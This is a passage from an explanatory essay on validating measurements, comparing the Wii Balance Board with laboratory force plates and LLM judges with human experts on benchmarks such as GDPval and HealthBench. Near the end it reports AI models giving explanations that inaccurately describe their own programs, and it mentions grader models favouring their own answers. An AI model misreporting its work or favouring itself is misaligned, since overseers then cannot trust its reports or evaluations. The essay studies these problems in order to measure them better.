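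The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness. The maintainers saw several patches for the same problem in successive rounds, which could have made them harsher or more lenient, but METR ruled this out.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check of 31 such patches for 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that this happens more often, although the audit covered only problems that were hard for its model, and a patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than the main estimate.

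METR adds several caveats. The AI models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might remove many of the faults, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates are out of date for current AI, but newer models do not make the 68% obsolete because it concerns human reviewers.

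### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

When a maintainer rejects a patch that the project once merged, one of the two decisions may be a mistake. Both may also be reasonable, because competent programmers can differ on how much tidying a patch needs. Much of the disagreement in METR's data seems to have been about details, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable but accepted only 68%. The experts who graded GDPval's tasks also disagreed with each other.

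If every item has one correct answer, statisticians can estimate each expert's error rate without knowing the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient. Their model, as described in the manual for the statistics software Stan, includes the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how often each rater gives each response to items of a given category.

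All three are unknown at first, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true category of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how common each category is and how often each rater errs.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

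In a simple case, raters' accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose several raters are equally accurate, make independent errors and answer yes-or-no questions. If each is right with probability *a*, any two agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 82% of items, *a* must be 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.1 would mean that they are wrong 90% of the time. If the raters differ in accuracy, three can be enough, but two are not, because many combinations of error rates fit the same pattern of agreement.

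Estimating experts' accuracy from their agreement works only if their errors are independent. Suppose three lawyers all believe that a repealed statute is still in force, and that the statute determines the correct grade for 10% of the memoranda they grade. If they make no other mistakes, they agree on every memorandum, and the method gives each an estimated accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 90%. Comparing the lawyers' grades with each other cannot reveal this shared error, whereas testing two force plates with known weights can reveal an error that both plates make.

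The method also assumes that each item has a single true category. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this assumption often fails for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. The same rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks hide it by forcing the rater to choose one answer.

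Suppose 100 raters must each label a comment toxic or not toxic, and 60 choose toxic. Perhaps those 60 think it is clearly toxic and the other 40 think it clearly isn't. Or perhaps only 20 think it is clearly toxic, and the other 80 would accept either label and choose at random, 40 for each. All 100 raters would accept the label "toxic" in the second case, but only 60 would in the first. A website that wants to remove anything a reasonable person could call toxic needs to know which case it has. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

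This affects validating LLM judges because people and models may resolve unclear cases differently. In a task on summary fluency, the researchers estimated how likely a judge that gave the negative answer was to also accept the positive one. Estimates ranged from 10% to 53% depending on the model. Two judges can therefore find the same answers acceptable for an item but give different ones when forced to choose.

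Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual forced-choice comparisons could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small made the decisions most consistent with people's but ranked seventh by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that measure and was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small.

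These rankings depend on an assumption about which answers the human raters would have accepted. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so the researchers built artificial sets of acceptable answers, using a range of values taken from the LLMs. The assumption affects the size of the loss but not the proof. If human raters seldom find two answers acceptable, the usual methods may do less harm than the largest figures suggest.

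Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. The second takes more effort per item. When a developer already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments as having them for the whole set. METR could similarly have asked its maintainers whether a reasonable colleague could merge each patch. A "yes" on a rejected human patch would have pointed to legitimate disagreement, while a "no" would have meant the reviewer thought the original decision was wrong.

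### When the AI is better than the expert

Agreement with experts becomes misleading once a grader is more accurate than they are. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items. A perfect grader agrees with the expert on 90% of them, because it differs on every item the expert gets wrong. A grader that copies the expert's mistakes agrees on 100% but is right on only 90%, so a developer who picks the grader with the highest agreement will pick the less accurate one.

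The same problem arises when an AI system finds a correct solution that the expert doesn't understand. The expert may mark it down and so record an error the system didn't make. Adding more experts will help only if some of them understand the solution.

The comparison with the balance board first fails here. If Nintendo built a board more accurate than any force plate, testing both on standing people would show only that they disagree, but a laboratory could load both with known weights to find out which was wrong. When an AI grader and an expert disagree about the quality of a legal memorandum, there is often no comparable test.

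In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the human engineers judged more tasks broken than the AI agents did. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative and missed some problems. That may be right, but the totals are equally consistent with the engineers being too quick to call a task broken.

Reviewers can settle part of this disagreement without relying on opinion. The largest difference was over tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common verdict for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A reviewer can show that a test checks too little by writing a plainly wrong patch that passes it. Even a reviewer who could not have solved the original problem can confirm the result.

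Developers can often split a judgement into claims like this, which are easier to check than the whole. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* applies the idea to reviewers weaker than the systems they review. When a generated test is not conclusive by itself, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the test results and other evidence and gives its verdict five times. The majority decides, and a tie counts as "uncertain". In one example, the small model rejected a patch because it had failed specific tests, a reason anyone could confirm by running them.

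A clerk can check that a legal memorandum cites real cases and gives the right deadline, even if the clerk could not have written the argument. It is harder to check whether the advice is wise. The court's decision offers some evidence, but clients sometimes lose despite good advice, and the decision may come years after the developer needed the score.

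## Agreement between the balance board and the force plate

Tests with dead weights measure a balance board's error, but clinicians want to measure people, who never stand perfectly still. In most validation studies, researchers therefore have volunteers stand on a board and on a force plate, and compare the scores. How much this reveals about the board depends on whether the volunteers use the devices one after the other or at the same time, and on the statistic used to compare the scores.

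### Thirty volunteers in separate trials

Clark and colleagues tested 30 people with no leg disorders. A blog summary of the study, tech4therapists' *Wii Balance Board vs. Force Plate* (2011), gives their average age as 23.7. Participants did four tests on each device, standing on one leg and on two, each with their eyes open and with their eyes closed. They repeated all the tests between one and 14 days later. The score was the path length of the centre of pressure.

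Clark and colleagues compared the scores using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. An ICC of 1 is perfect. The ICC between each device's scores from the two visits ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, depending on the device and the test. The ICC between the board and the plate ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. The researchers called both ranges good to excellent and concluded that the board is a valid tool for assessing standing balance. However, the minimum detectable change (MDC), the smallest change in one person's score that exceeds measurement error, was larger for the board than for the plate in three of the four tests.

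It would be easy to read an ICC of 0.77 as meaning that the board's errors account for the missing 0.23. But the volunteers used the devices in separate trials, with a 60-second rest in between according to Kaewkaen, Uthama and colleagues (2019), in *Validity and Reliability of the Wii Balance Board for Static Balance Assessment*. Nobody sways in exactly the same way twice, so the difference between the two scores has three parts:

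difference = board's error − plate's error + change in the person's sway

Suppose a study tests the board and the force plate in separate trials. A person's path length typically changes by 4 cm from one trial to the next, and the errors of the two devices together typically come to 1 cm. If the changes and the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two devices' scores is √(16 + 1) = 4.1 cm. With two perfect devices it would be 4.0 cm, so the study can hardly distinguish a good board from a perfect one.

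Clark's team randomised the order of the devices, so practice or tiredness should not have consistently favoured one of them. This does not reduce the ordinary variation from trial to trial.

Park and Lee (2014), in *Validity and reliability of balance assessment software*, provide a useful comparison. They measured 20 healthy adults with the board on two days and with a force plate on a third. These are the ICCs for path length:

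| Test | Board against board, another day | Board against plate, another day |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs, eyes open | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Two legs, eyes closed | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| One leg, eyes open | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| One leg, eyes closed | 0.79 | 0.84 |

In both one-leg tests, the board's scores matched the plate's slightly better than they matched the board's own scores from another day. With only 20 volunteers, differences this small mean little, but they suggest that most of the disagreement came from the volunteers rather than the change of device.

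The same design can also hide a real bias. When the volunteers stood on one leg with their eyes closed, the path averaged 81 cm on the board and 70 cm on the plate. Everybody used the plate last, so the difference may be because the board read too high or because the volunteers had become steadier.

Kaewkaen and colleagues also tested the devices in separate trials, with 32 young adults, and got a very different result. Repeated board scores agreed fairly well, with ICCs of 0.66 to 0.76, but the ICCs between board and plate were only 0.03 to 0.07. With feet together and eyes open, the average path was 71 mm on the board and 179 mm on the plate. With one foot in front of the other, it was 125 mm and 503 mm.

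Kaewkaen and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have found the board easy because they knew it from games. Familiarity can hardly explain a fourfold difference. A fault in the study's custom software is more likely, since Park and Lee's volunteers averaged 360 mm on the board in a similar 30-second test, and Kaewkaen and colleagues conclude that their software needs improvement. Multiplying the board's scores by a constant would not fix them, because the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between the devices. The study is good evidence that a repeatable score can be wrong, but weak evidence about the board's sensors.

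### Putting the board on top of the plate

Researchers can remove the person's variation from the comparison by having the volunteer stand on the board while it sits on the plate. The same force then passes through both devices at the same moment, so both record any wobble, and the difference between their readings comes only from the devices' errors.

Stacking needs some corrections. The plate also carries the weight of the board, which presses down at the middle and pulls the plate's centre of pressure towards it. Pavan, Cardaioli and colleagues (2015), in *A contribution to the validation of the Wii Balance Board*, give the relation:

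position on the plate = position on the board × P / (P + W)

The force plate carries the board's weight as well as the person's, which shifts the measured position toward the centre. For a 700 N person on a 35 N board, the plate records a position 20 mm from the centre as 20 × 700/735 = 19.0 mm. Researchers who ignored this would conclude that the board exaggerates sway by 5%. The board also lifts the person a few centimetres above the plate, which changes the effect of sideways forces. Vredeveld, Stins and colleagues (2025) corrected for both effects in *Closing the gap while standing still*. They had connected the devices to separate computers, so they also had to synchronise the recordings by matching the signals from one corner.

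In *Comparison of a laboratory grade force platform with a Nintendo Wii* (2013), Huurnink and colleagues stacked the two devices and tested 14 healthy people balancing on one leg. Each person did three tasks ten times, for a total of 420 trials. The tasks were standing with eyes open, standing with eyes closed, and keeping their balance after a sideways hop. The typical gap between the positions the two devices measured was about 0.3 mm with eyes open, 0.6 mm with eyes closed and 0.7 mm after the hop.

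The researchers then compared two summary scores. One was sway velocity, which is path length divided by time, and the other was the average distance of the sway. The board gave higher values for both:

| Task | Sway velocity: average excess (standard deviation) | Sway distance: average excess (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes open | 5.3% (1.9%) | 3.5% (0.7%) |
| Eyes closed | 4.0% (1.4%) | 3.7% (0.5%) |
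| After a hop | 4.6% (1.6%) | 3.6% (1.0%) |

Across the 140 trials of each task, the board's scores correlated with the plate's at above 0.996. Huurnink and colleagues concluded that the board is accurate enough for single-leg balance tests.

Vredeveld and colleagues' data show how much the study design matters, because repeating the test changed the scores far more than switching the device did. They measured 30 healthy adults twice with the board and plate stacked. For path length on two legs with eyes open, the ICC between the plate's two measurements of the same people was 0.59. The ICC between the board and the plate at the same moment was 0.94 in one series and 0.90 in the other.

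### Why a correlation is not enough

Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 whenever they lie on a rising straight line, so a correlation of 0.996 doesn't show that the board and the plate give nearly the same values. If a plate measures path lengths of 10, 20 and 30 cm for three people, a board that measures 12, 22 and 32 cm has a correlation of exactly 1 with the plate, and so does a board that measures 20, 40 and 60 cm.

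Huurnink and colleagues also reported correlations of 0.998 and 0.999 between the positions the two devices recorded over time. These correlations are even less informative about path length. If the true sway has a standard deviation of 5 mm and a board adds random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, the correlation will still be 0.998, even though the jitter lengthens the path at every reading.

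The statisticians Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, criticised medical researchers for judging agreement by correlation. They proposed working directly with the differences. For each person, subtract one device's score from the other's, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of all these differences. The mean is the systematic bias. The limits of agreement are:

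mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. For sway velocity with eyes open, the figures from Huurnink's team give limits of 5.3% ± 1.96 × 1.9%, so the board will usually read between 1.6% and 9.0% too high on a single trial. Subtracting the average bias will usually bring the reading within 3.7 percentage points of the plate's.

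These limits are easy to confuse with the confidence interval for the average bias, which is much narrower (5.0% to 5.6%). The 140 trials give a precise estimate of the average, but the error on the next trial may still fall outside that interval.

Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. If the points form a level band, the bias is the same for steady and unsteady people. If the band slopes, the bias depends on how much a person sways, and a single pair of limits is misleading. Clark and colleagues found no such slope in any of their tests. A plot can reveal a problem even when the correlation is high. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater scores low values higher and high values lower than the other does, although the correlation is 0.94.

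The method has become standard. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the agreement studies it covered used the method. Researchers still have to decide how much error they can accept for a particular use, preferably before they see the data.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

The ICC compresses agreement into a single number, and it comes in several versions. They start from a model in which each score is a sum, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out:

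score = overall average + person's difference from the average + device's bias + random error

Each of the last three parts has a variance. The two main versions of the ICC differ in whether they count the variance from the devices as error:

consistency ICC = person variance / (person variance + random error variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = person variance / (person variance + device variance + random error variance)

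Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on the purpose. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of people rating photographs of faces. If a researcher only wants to pick the highest-rated faces, it hardly matters that one rater scores everybody higher, so consistency is enough. If the researcher wants all the faces above a fixed score, the raters must agree on the actual scores. Similarly, consistency is enough for ranking patients by sway on one board, but a clinic that compares board scores with a cut-off from force plates needs absolute agreement.

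The three people have path lengths of 10, 20 and 30 cm on the plate and 12, 22 and 32 cm on the board. The variance between people is 100. The devices' averages are 20 and 22, which have a variance of 2. The board is exactly 2 cm too high every time, so there is no random error. The consistency ICC is 100/100 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 100/(100 + 2) = 0.98.

A second group has three people whose balance is more alike. The plate gives 19, 20 and 21 cm, and the board gives 21, 22 and 23 cm. The consistency ICC is still 1, but the variance between people is only 1, so the absolute-agreement ICC falls to 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The board is 2 cm too high in both groups, but the absolute-agreement ICC is excellent in the first and poor in the second, only because the people in the second are more alike. The Bland-Altman method gives the same result for both groups, a bias of 2 cm with no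 scatter.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (*Intraclass correlation*, 2019) recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), along with a simpler version that ignores which device produced which score. If all three are nearly equal, there is no sign of bias between the devices. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, the devices differ systematically.

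### Sideways sway on two legs

Vredeveld and colleagues measured the absolute agreement between the board and the plate. Their volunteers were on average 55 years old, much older than Clark's. Almost every measure had an ICC above 0.900, including path length, the area of the sway and forward-backward velocity. When the volunteers stood on one leg, every ICC was above 0.95. When they stood on two legs, sideways velocity had an ICC of only 0.57 to 0.71, and the board overestimated it by an average of 30 to 45%, depending on the test.

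The result looks less strange beside the figures for the same measure on one leg:

| Sideways velocity, first series | Two legs, eyes open | Right leg, first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the plate (cm/s) | 0.425 | 3.685 |
| Average on the board (cm/s) | 0.534 | 3.792 |
| Bias (cm/s) | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Standard deviation of the differences (cm/s) | 0.041 | 0.144 |
| Standard deviation between people on the plate (cm/s) | 0.126 | 1.302 |
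| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.650 | 0.991 |

The board's bias was almost the same in both tests, and its random error was larger on one leg. The ICC was still much higher on one leg because people's sway speeds vary about ten times as much there. This is the same effect as in the worked example, now in real people. The low ICC in the other test is still a fair warning, because an error of 0.11 cm/s matters little when someone sways at 3.7 cm/s but a great deal when they sway at 0.4 cm/s.

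Vredeveld and colleagues think the cause is noise. When people stood on two legs, the board's sideways signal contained more rapid movement than the plate's, mainly at 2.5 or more cycles per second. People standing quietly make most of their corrections at less than one cycle per second, so the rapid movement is probably not real sway. The software removed only movements faster than 10 cycles per second, so it let this noise through. People hardly sway sideways on two legs, so even a little noise is a large share of the signal.

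The published figures also give an estimated consistency ICC of 0.87 to 0.94 for sideways velocity on two legs, so most of the disagreement is bias. However, the bias varies from person to person. Scores were less spread out on the board than on the plate, as one would expect if noise adds most to the scores of the steadiest people. When two people's velocities differ by 0.10 cm/s on the plate, they differ on average by only 0.07 to 0.08 cm/s on the board. If this also holds for changes within one person, the board would understate a patient's improvement by roughly a quarter.

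The bias in path length varies between studies. Vredeveld's board read on average 8 to 15% too high when people stood on two legs and 0.5 to 2.6% too high when they stood on one. Pavan and colleagues also stacked the devices and tested 28 students on two legs, but their board read slightly too low, by an average of 0.6 to 5.6 mm on paths of several hundred millimetres. The filter may explain part of the discrepancy. Huurnink and colleagues calculated that raising their cut-off from 12 cycles per second to 20 or 40 would have increased sway velocity by 2% or 5%. Changing the filter can therefore alter the score by as much as changing the device did in their study. Any percentage given for the board's bias applies only to the software and task used to measure it.

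Some of the high ICCs are very uncertain. In the second series, the ICC for path length on two legs with eyes open was 0.901, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.977. The absolute-agreement ICC includes an estimate of how much devices differ from each other, and two devices provide very little evidence for that. The differences between the two devices' readings are much clearer, and more useful to a clinician than such an uncertain ICC. The board read 2.1 cm too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 cm, which puts the average bias between about 1.7 and 2.5 cm.

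### The dispute of 2014

In the title of a letter published in the *Journal of Biomechanics* in February 2014, Pagnacco and four colleagues asked whether the conclusions of the single-leg study by Huurnink's team were justified. That April, *Gait & Posture* published Pagnacco, Bundle and colleagues' *Letter to the editor* (2014), in which the same five researchers asked the same question about Clark's 2010 study. Three of the five had written the 2011 paper that advised people to use the board only as a toy.

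According to the reply from Huurnink and colleagues, the critics called the conclusions of the single-leg study misleading and unsupported. They argued that a high correlation does not establish agreement and proposed using the ICC instead. They expected significantly different results if the same people were tested on both types of device, and they also objected to the force plate used as the reference.

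Two of the critics, Guido Pagnacco and Elena Oggero, declared a link to Vestibular Technologies, a company that makes force platforms and other balance-testing devices and could lose sales to a cheap substitute. That link is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether correlation measures agreement. Bland and Altman had already argued that it doesn't, two decades before Nintendo sold a balance board. Huurnink and colleagues declared no conflict of interest.

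In their reply, Huurnink and colleagues agreed that the two devices are not interchangeable, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that they had reported the bias and the standard deviation of the differences as well as correlations. They considered the ICC redundant but calculated it anyway. The consistency ICC was 1.00 for both sway velocity and sway distance. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.99 for velocity and 1.00 for distance, but the lower confidence limits were 0.62 and 0.63, below 0.75, their minimum for interchangeable devices.

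Their main defence was that a consistent bias does little harm if a study uses one device throughout. A board that reads 5% too high for both the treated and the untreated group gives nearly the right percentage difference between them. The error that matters is then the random part, which was small compared with the variation in people. One person's sway velocity varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 13%. If the board's inconsistency of 1.9% is independent of that, the total is √(13² + 1.9²) = 13.1%, so a perfect device would hardly have made the study more precise.

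This defence answers the critics for group comparisons on one leg, and it fits the advice of Bartlett and colleagues to compare readings from the same device. It does not apply when a clinician compares a patient's board score with values from a plate. In Vredeveld's first series on two legs with eyes open, the average path length was 19.7 cm on the plate and 21.5 cm on the board. If a clinic treated anything above 20 cm as a warning sign, the average healthy volunteer would be flagged on the board but not on the plate. The defence also requires the bias to be the same for everyone, which is not the case for sideways velocity on two legs.

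Even in the single-leg study, part of the error seems to depend on who is being measured. The limits of agreement for one trial with eyes open are 7.4 percentage points apart. If the errors on different trials were independent, averaging a person's ten trials would have narrowed the gap to 7.4/√10 = 2.3 points, but it narrowed only to 5.4. The board must therefore overestimate some people's sway consistently more than others'. Body weight may be one reason. In Pavan's study, it accounted for 27% of the variation in the path length error, although Pavan and colleagues call the relationship weak.

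This kind of error varies from person to person, so it doesn't cancel out, as a uniform bias would, when a therapist compares two patients on the same board. Huurnink and colleagues acknowledge that users should take these ranges into account when comparing individuals.

Huurnink's team had also warned that noise would matter more when people stood on two legs. They calculated that measured sway velocity could be up to 15% too high for a light person who sways very little. In one of Vredeveld's later two-leg tests, it was about 15% too high on average.

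Clark's team published a reply, *Author response to the letter* (2014), and *Gait & Posture* printed comments from other researchers, including Reed-Jones's *Current Limitations of the Wii's Validity* (2014). The objection to correlation is weaker against the 2010 study, which used ICCs and Bland-Altman plots. Its larger weakness is that it tested the board and the force plate in separate trials, which adds variation that would normally make a board look worse than it is.

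Clark, Mentiplay and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the Wii Balance Board*, later reviewed 25 studies, 21 of which compared the board with another force platform. The association between the devices was generally excellent when researchers calculated the same measure on both, though a strong association does not rule out a constant bias. Ross Clark led both the review and the 2010 study, so the review is not an independent check on his earlier work. But the comparisons it includes from other teams support his earlier findings for most measures.

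The review also found features that the studies with poor results had in common, including small samples, unusual reference devices, two-leg tests shorter than 30 seconds and software for Apple's iOS. Some studies compared a centre-of-pressure measure from the board with a summary score from the other platform. Even two perfect instruments could disagree in such a test, because the scores measure different things.

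## Agreement between automated graders and experts

In 2023, when LLM judges were new, Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges' verdicts on chatbot answers with those of human evaluators. The judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) recount in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Many developers have since adopted this comparison as their standard and consider a judge good enough to use if it agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert would.

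Automated graders are easier to validate than balance boards in one respect. A text doesn't change between readings, so an expert and a grader can score exactly the same performance, as a board and a force plate do when researchers stack them. The main difficulty is that the experts used as the reference disagree with each other far more often than two good force plates do.

### OpenAI's grader for GDPval

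The grader that OpenAI built for GDPval, its set of realistic work tasks, is based on GPT-5. It compares an AI system's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For each comparison, they calculate:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

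These averages leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was likely to grade them badly. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and struggled with sounds other than speech. Missing fonts could also make a document look different to the grader than to a person.

Agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They still recommend human experts for grading. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the 65.7% agreement is for a grader built on an older model and doesn't show how well a current one could do.

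The figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Experts rated the work of GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, better than the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. If there were no ties, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts in 87.5% of those comparisons, and in an average of 71% across the four OpenAI models whose win rates Patwardhan and colleagues list. This average is not directly comparable to the real grader's, because ties would lower the 71% and the real grader's average also covers other companies' models. But it shows that a grader can often agree with experts without assessing the work, if one side usually wins.

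The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of a grader's errors. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, and two graders each disagree with them on 34, an agreement rate of 66%. One grader errs 17 times in each direction, so it also gives the AI a win rate of 40%. The other makes all 34 errors in the AI's favour, so it gives the AI a win rate of 74%. A developer who wants to know the win rate should therefore compare the experts' rate with the grader's, as Bland and Altman did with average readings.

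### Agreement between humans is not a ceiling

Borgohain and Mariathas describe disagreement between physicians as "a structural ceiling on performance". This disagreement limits how well a grader can match a physician, but a grader can still agree with a physician more than physicians agree with each other.

Suppose that one piece of work in every pair is truly better, that there are no ties, and that each expert picks the better one with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, the formula for equally accurate raters, applied to GDPval's 71%, gives:

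a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, so a = 0.82

A perfect grader would therefore match an expert 82% of the time. If a grader is right with probability *g* and matches an expert 66% of the time:

0.82 × g + 0.18 × (1 − g) = 0.66, so g = 0.75

The 5-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about 7 points in accuracy. The grader would make about 1.4 times as many mistakes as an expert.

The choice of reference matters too. If three such experts vote, the majority is right 92% of the time, and every grader that is better than chance matches the majority more often than it matches one expert:

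| Grader is right | Matches one expert | Matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 66% | 71% |
| 82% (same as an expert) | 71% | 77% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 100% | 82% | 92% |

A grader that is right 75% of the time agrees with the majority of experts as often as two experts agree with each other. The grader makes more mistakes than an individual expert, but comparing those two agreement rates would make it look just as good. A fair comparison would test both the grader and an individual expert against the majority of other experts.

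In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to assess formulas that AI systems had proposed. The judges' agreement with the majority verdict of five experts was within the range found between pairs of individual experts. The judges may be as good as the experts, but comparing them with a majority verdict instead of with individual experts gave them an advantage.

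The calculation for GDPval depends on experts erring independently. Suppose instead that all experts are wrong on the same 10% of comparisons, perhaps because they all prefer a certain layout, and err independently on the rest. If they agree 71% of the time, each expert would be right only 72% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with each expert 72% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agree with each other.

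OpenAI asked other professionals to re-rate a sample of GDPval tasks on which experts had judged GPT-5's work worse than the human's. In about 23% of these second ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better. Some of the original verdicts may have been mistakes, while others may have been close calls with no right answer, for which an expert's accuracy has no clear meaning.

### Physicians and medical answers

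HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI systems on health questions. Each case is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and physicians have written criteria for grading the reply, such as whether it tells the user to go to an emergency department. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply gains points for good content and loses points for dangerous advice.

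To validate the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 items, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Two physicians usually labelled each item "met" or "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them at that rate.

OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of items that both raters label "met", divided by the total number of "met" labels the two raters give. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "not met". For every 100 items, the experts label 77 "met", so the judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 2 × 77/(100 + 77) = 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.44.

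The actual judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That can be a modest achievement when experts often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a medical comparison by Bedi and colleagues, in which a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians. This was slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians, but neither figure is high.

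The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench items. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, while the criterion explained 15.8% and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for each physician's strictness, as a clinic can subtract a balance board's average bias, would therefore not bring these physicians into agreement.

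Raters agreed much more often on replies that were clearly good. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where more than 94% of verdicts were favourable and 38.5% where fewer than half were. This is partly arithmetic, because raters who nearly all say "met" can hardly disagree. Still, a developer who validates an automated grader mostly on easy cases will overestimate how well it agrees with experts.

Some disagreement seems avoidable. When a conversation lacked important context or its wording was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds were no higher when the medical facts were uncertain. Clearer test questions might therefore give a more reliable reference, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

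The choice of physicians also changes the result. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared an LLM judge with two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. The judge's macro F1 was 0.779 against a group of 90, 80 of them residents still in training, and 0.738 against a group of 45 fully qualified physicians, most of them attending physicians. With so many decisions, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the second group is the better reference, a developer who hired only the first would overestimate the judge's performance.

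### A judge that missed every failure

An automated grader can agree with a human on 97% of responses while missing every fault. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked AI models to write programs that predict risks, such as whether a child welfare hotline will receive another report about a child. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 then assessed whether each model's explanation accurately described its program. To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 105 responses by hand and found three inaccurate explanations. The judge rated all 105 accurate, so it agreed with the researcher on 102 responses (97%) but missed all three inaccurate explanations.

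Cohen's kappa exposes this problem. It measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds what their label frequencies would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge chose "accurate" for 100% of responses and the researcher for 97.1%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 1 × 0.971 + 0 × 0.029 = 97.1% of responses. The observed agreement was also 97.1%, so kappa is 0.

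The judge and the researcher also labeled the same 105 responses for whether the model claimed to have predicted the right quantity. They agreed on only 92, but both used several labels, and kappa was 0.76. A developer who looked only at raw agreement would trust the judge more on the question where it had found nothing.

The judge may still be able to recognise inaccurate explanations despite a kappa of 0, because a judge that catches half of all failures would miss three out of three one time in eight. Zhang and Coston also checked the judge on 45 responses that they had chosen for being unusual or hard to score. It agreed with the researcher on 43 of these, and kappa was 0.65. These figures imply that one of them found four inaccurate explanations and the other found two of those four. A developer can learn more by labelling more failures, which can be deliberately added to the sample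 as long as nobody then mistakes the sample's failure rate for the real one.

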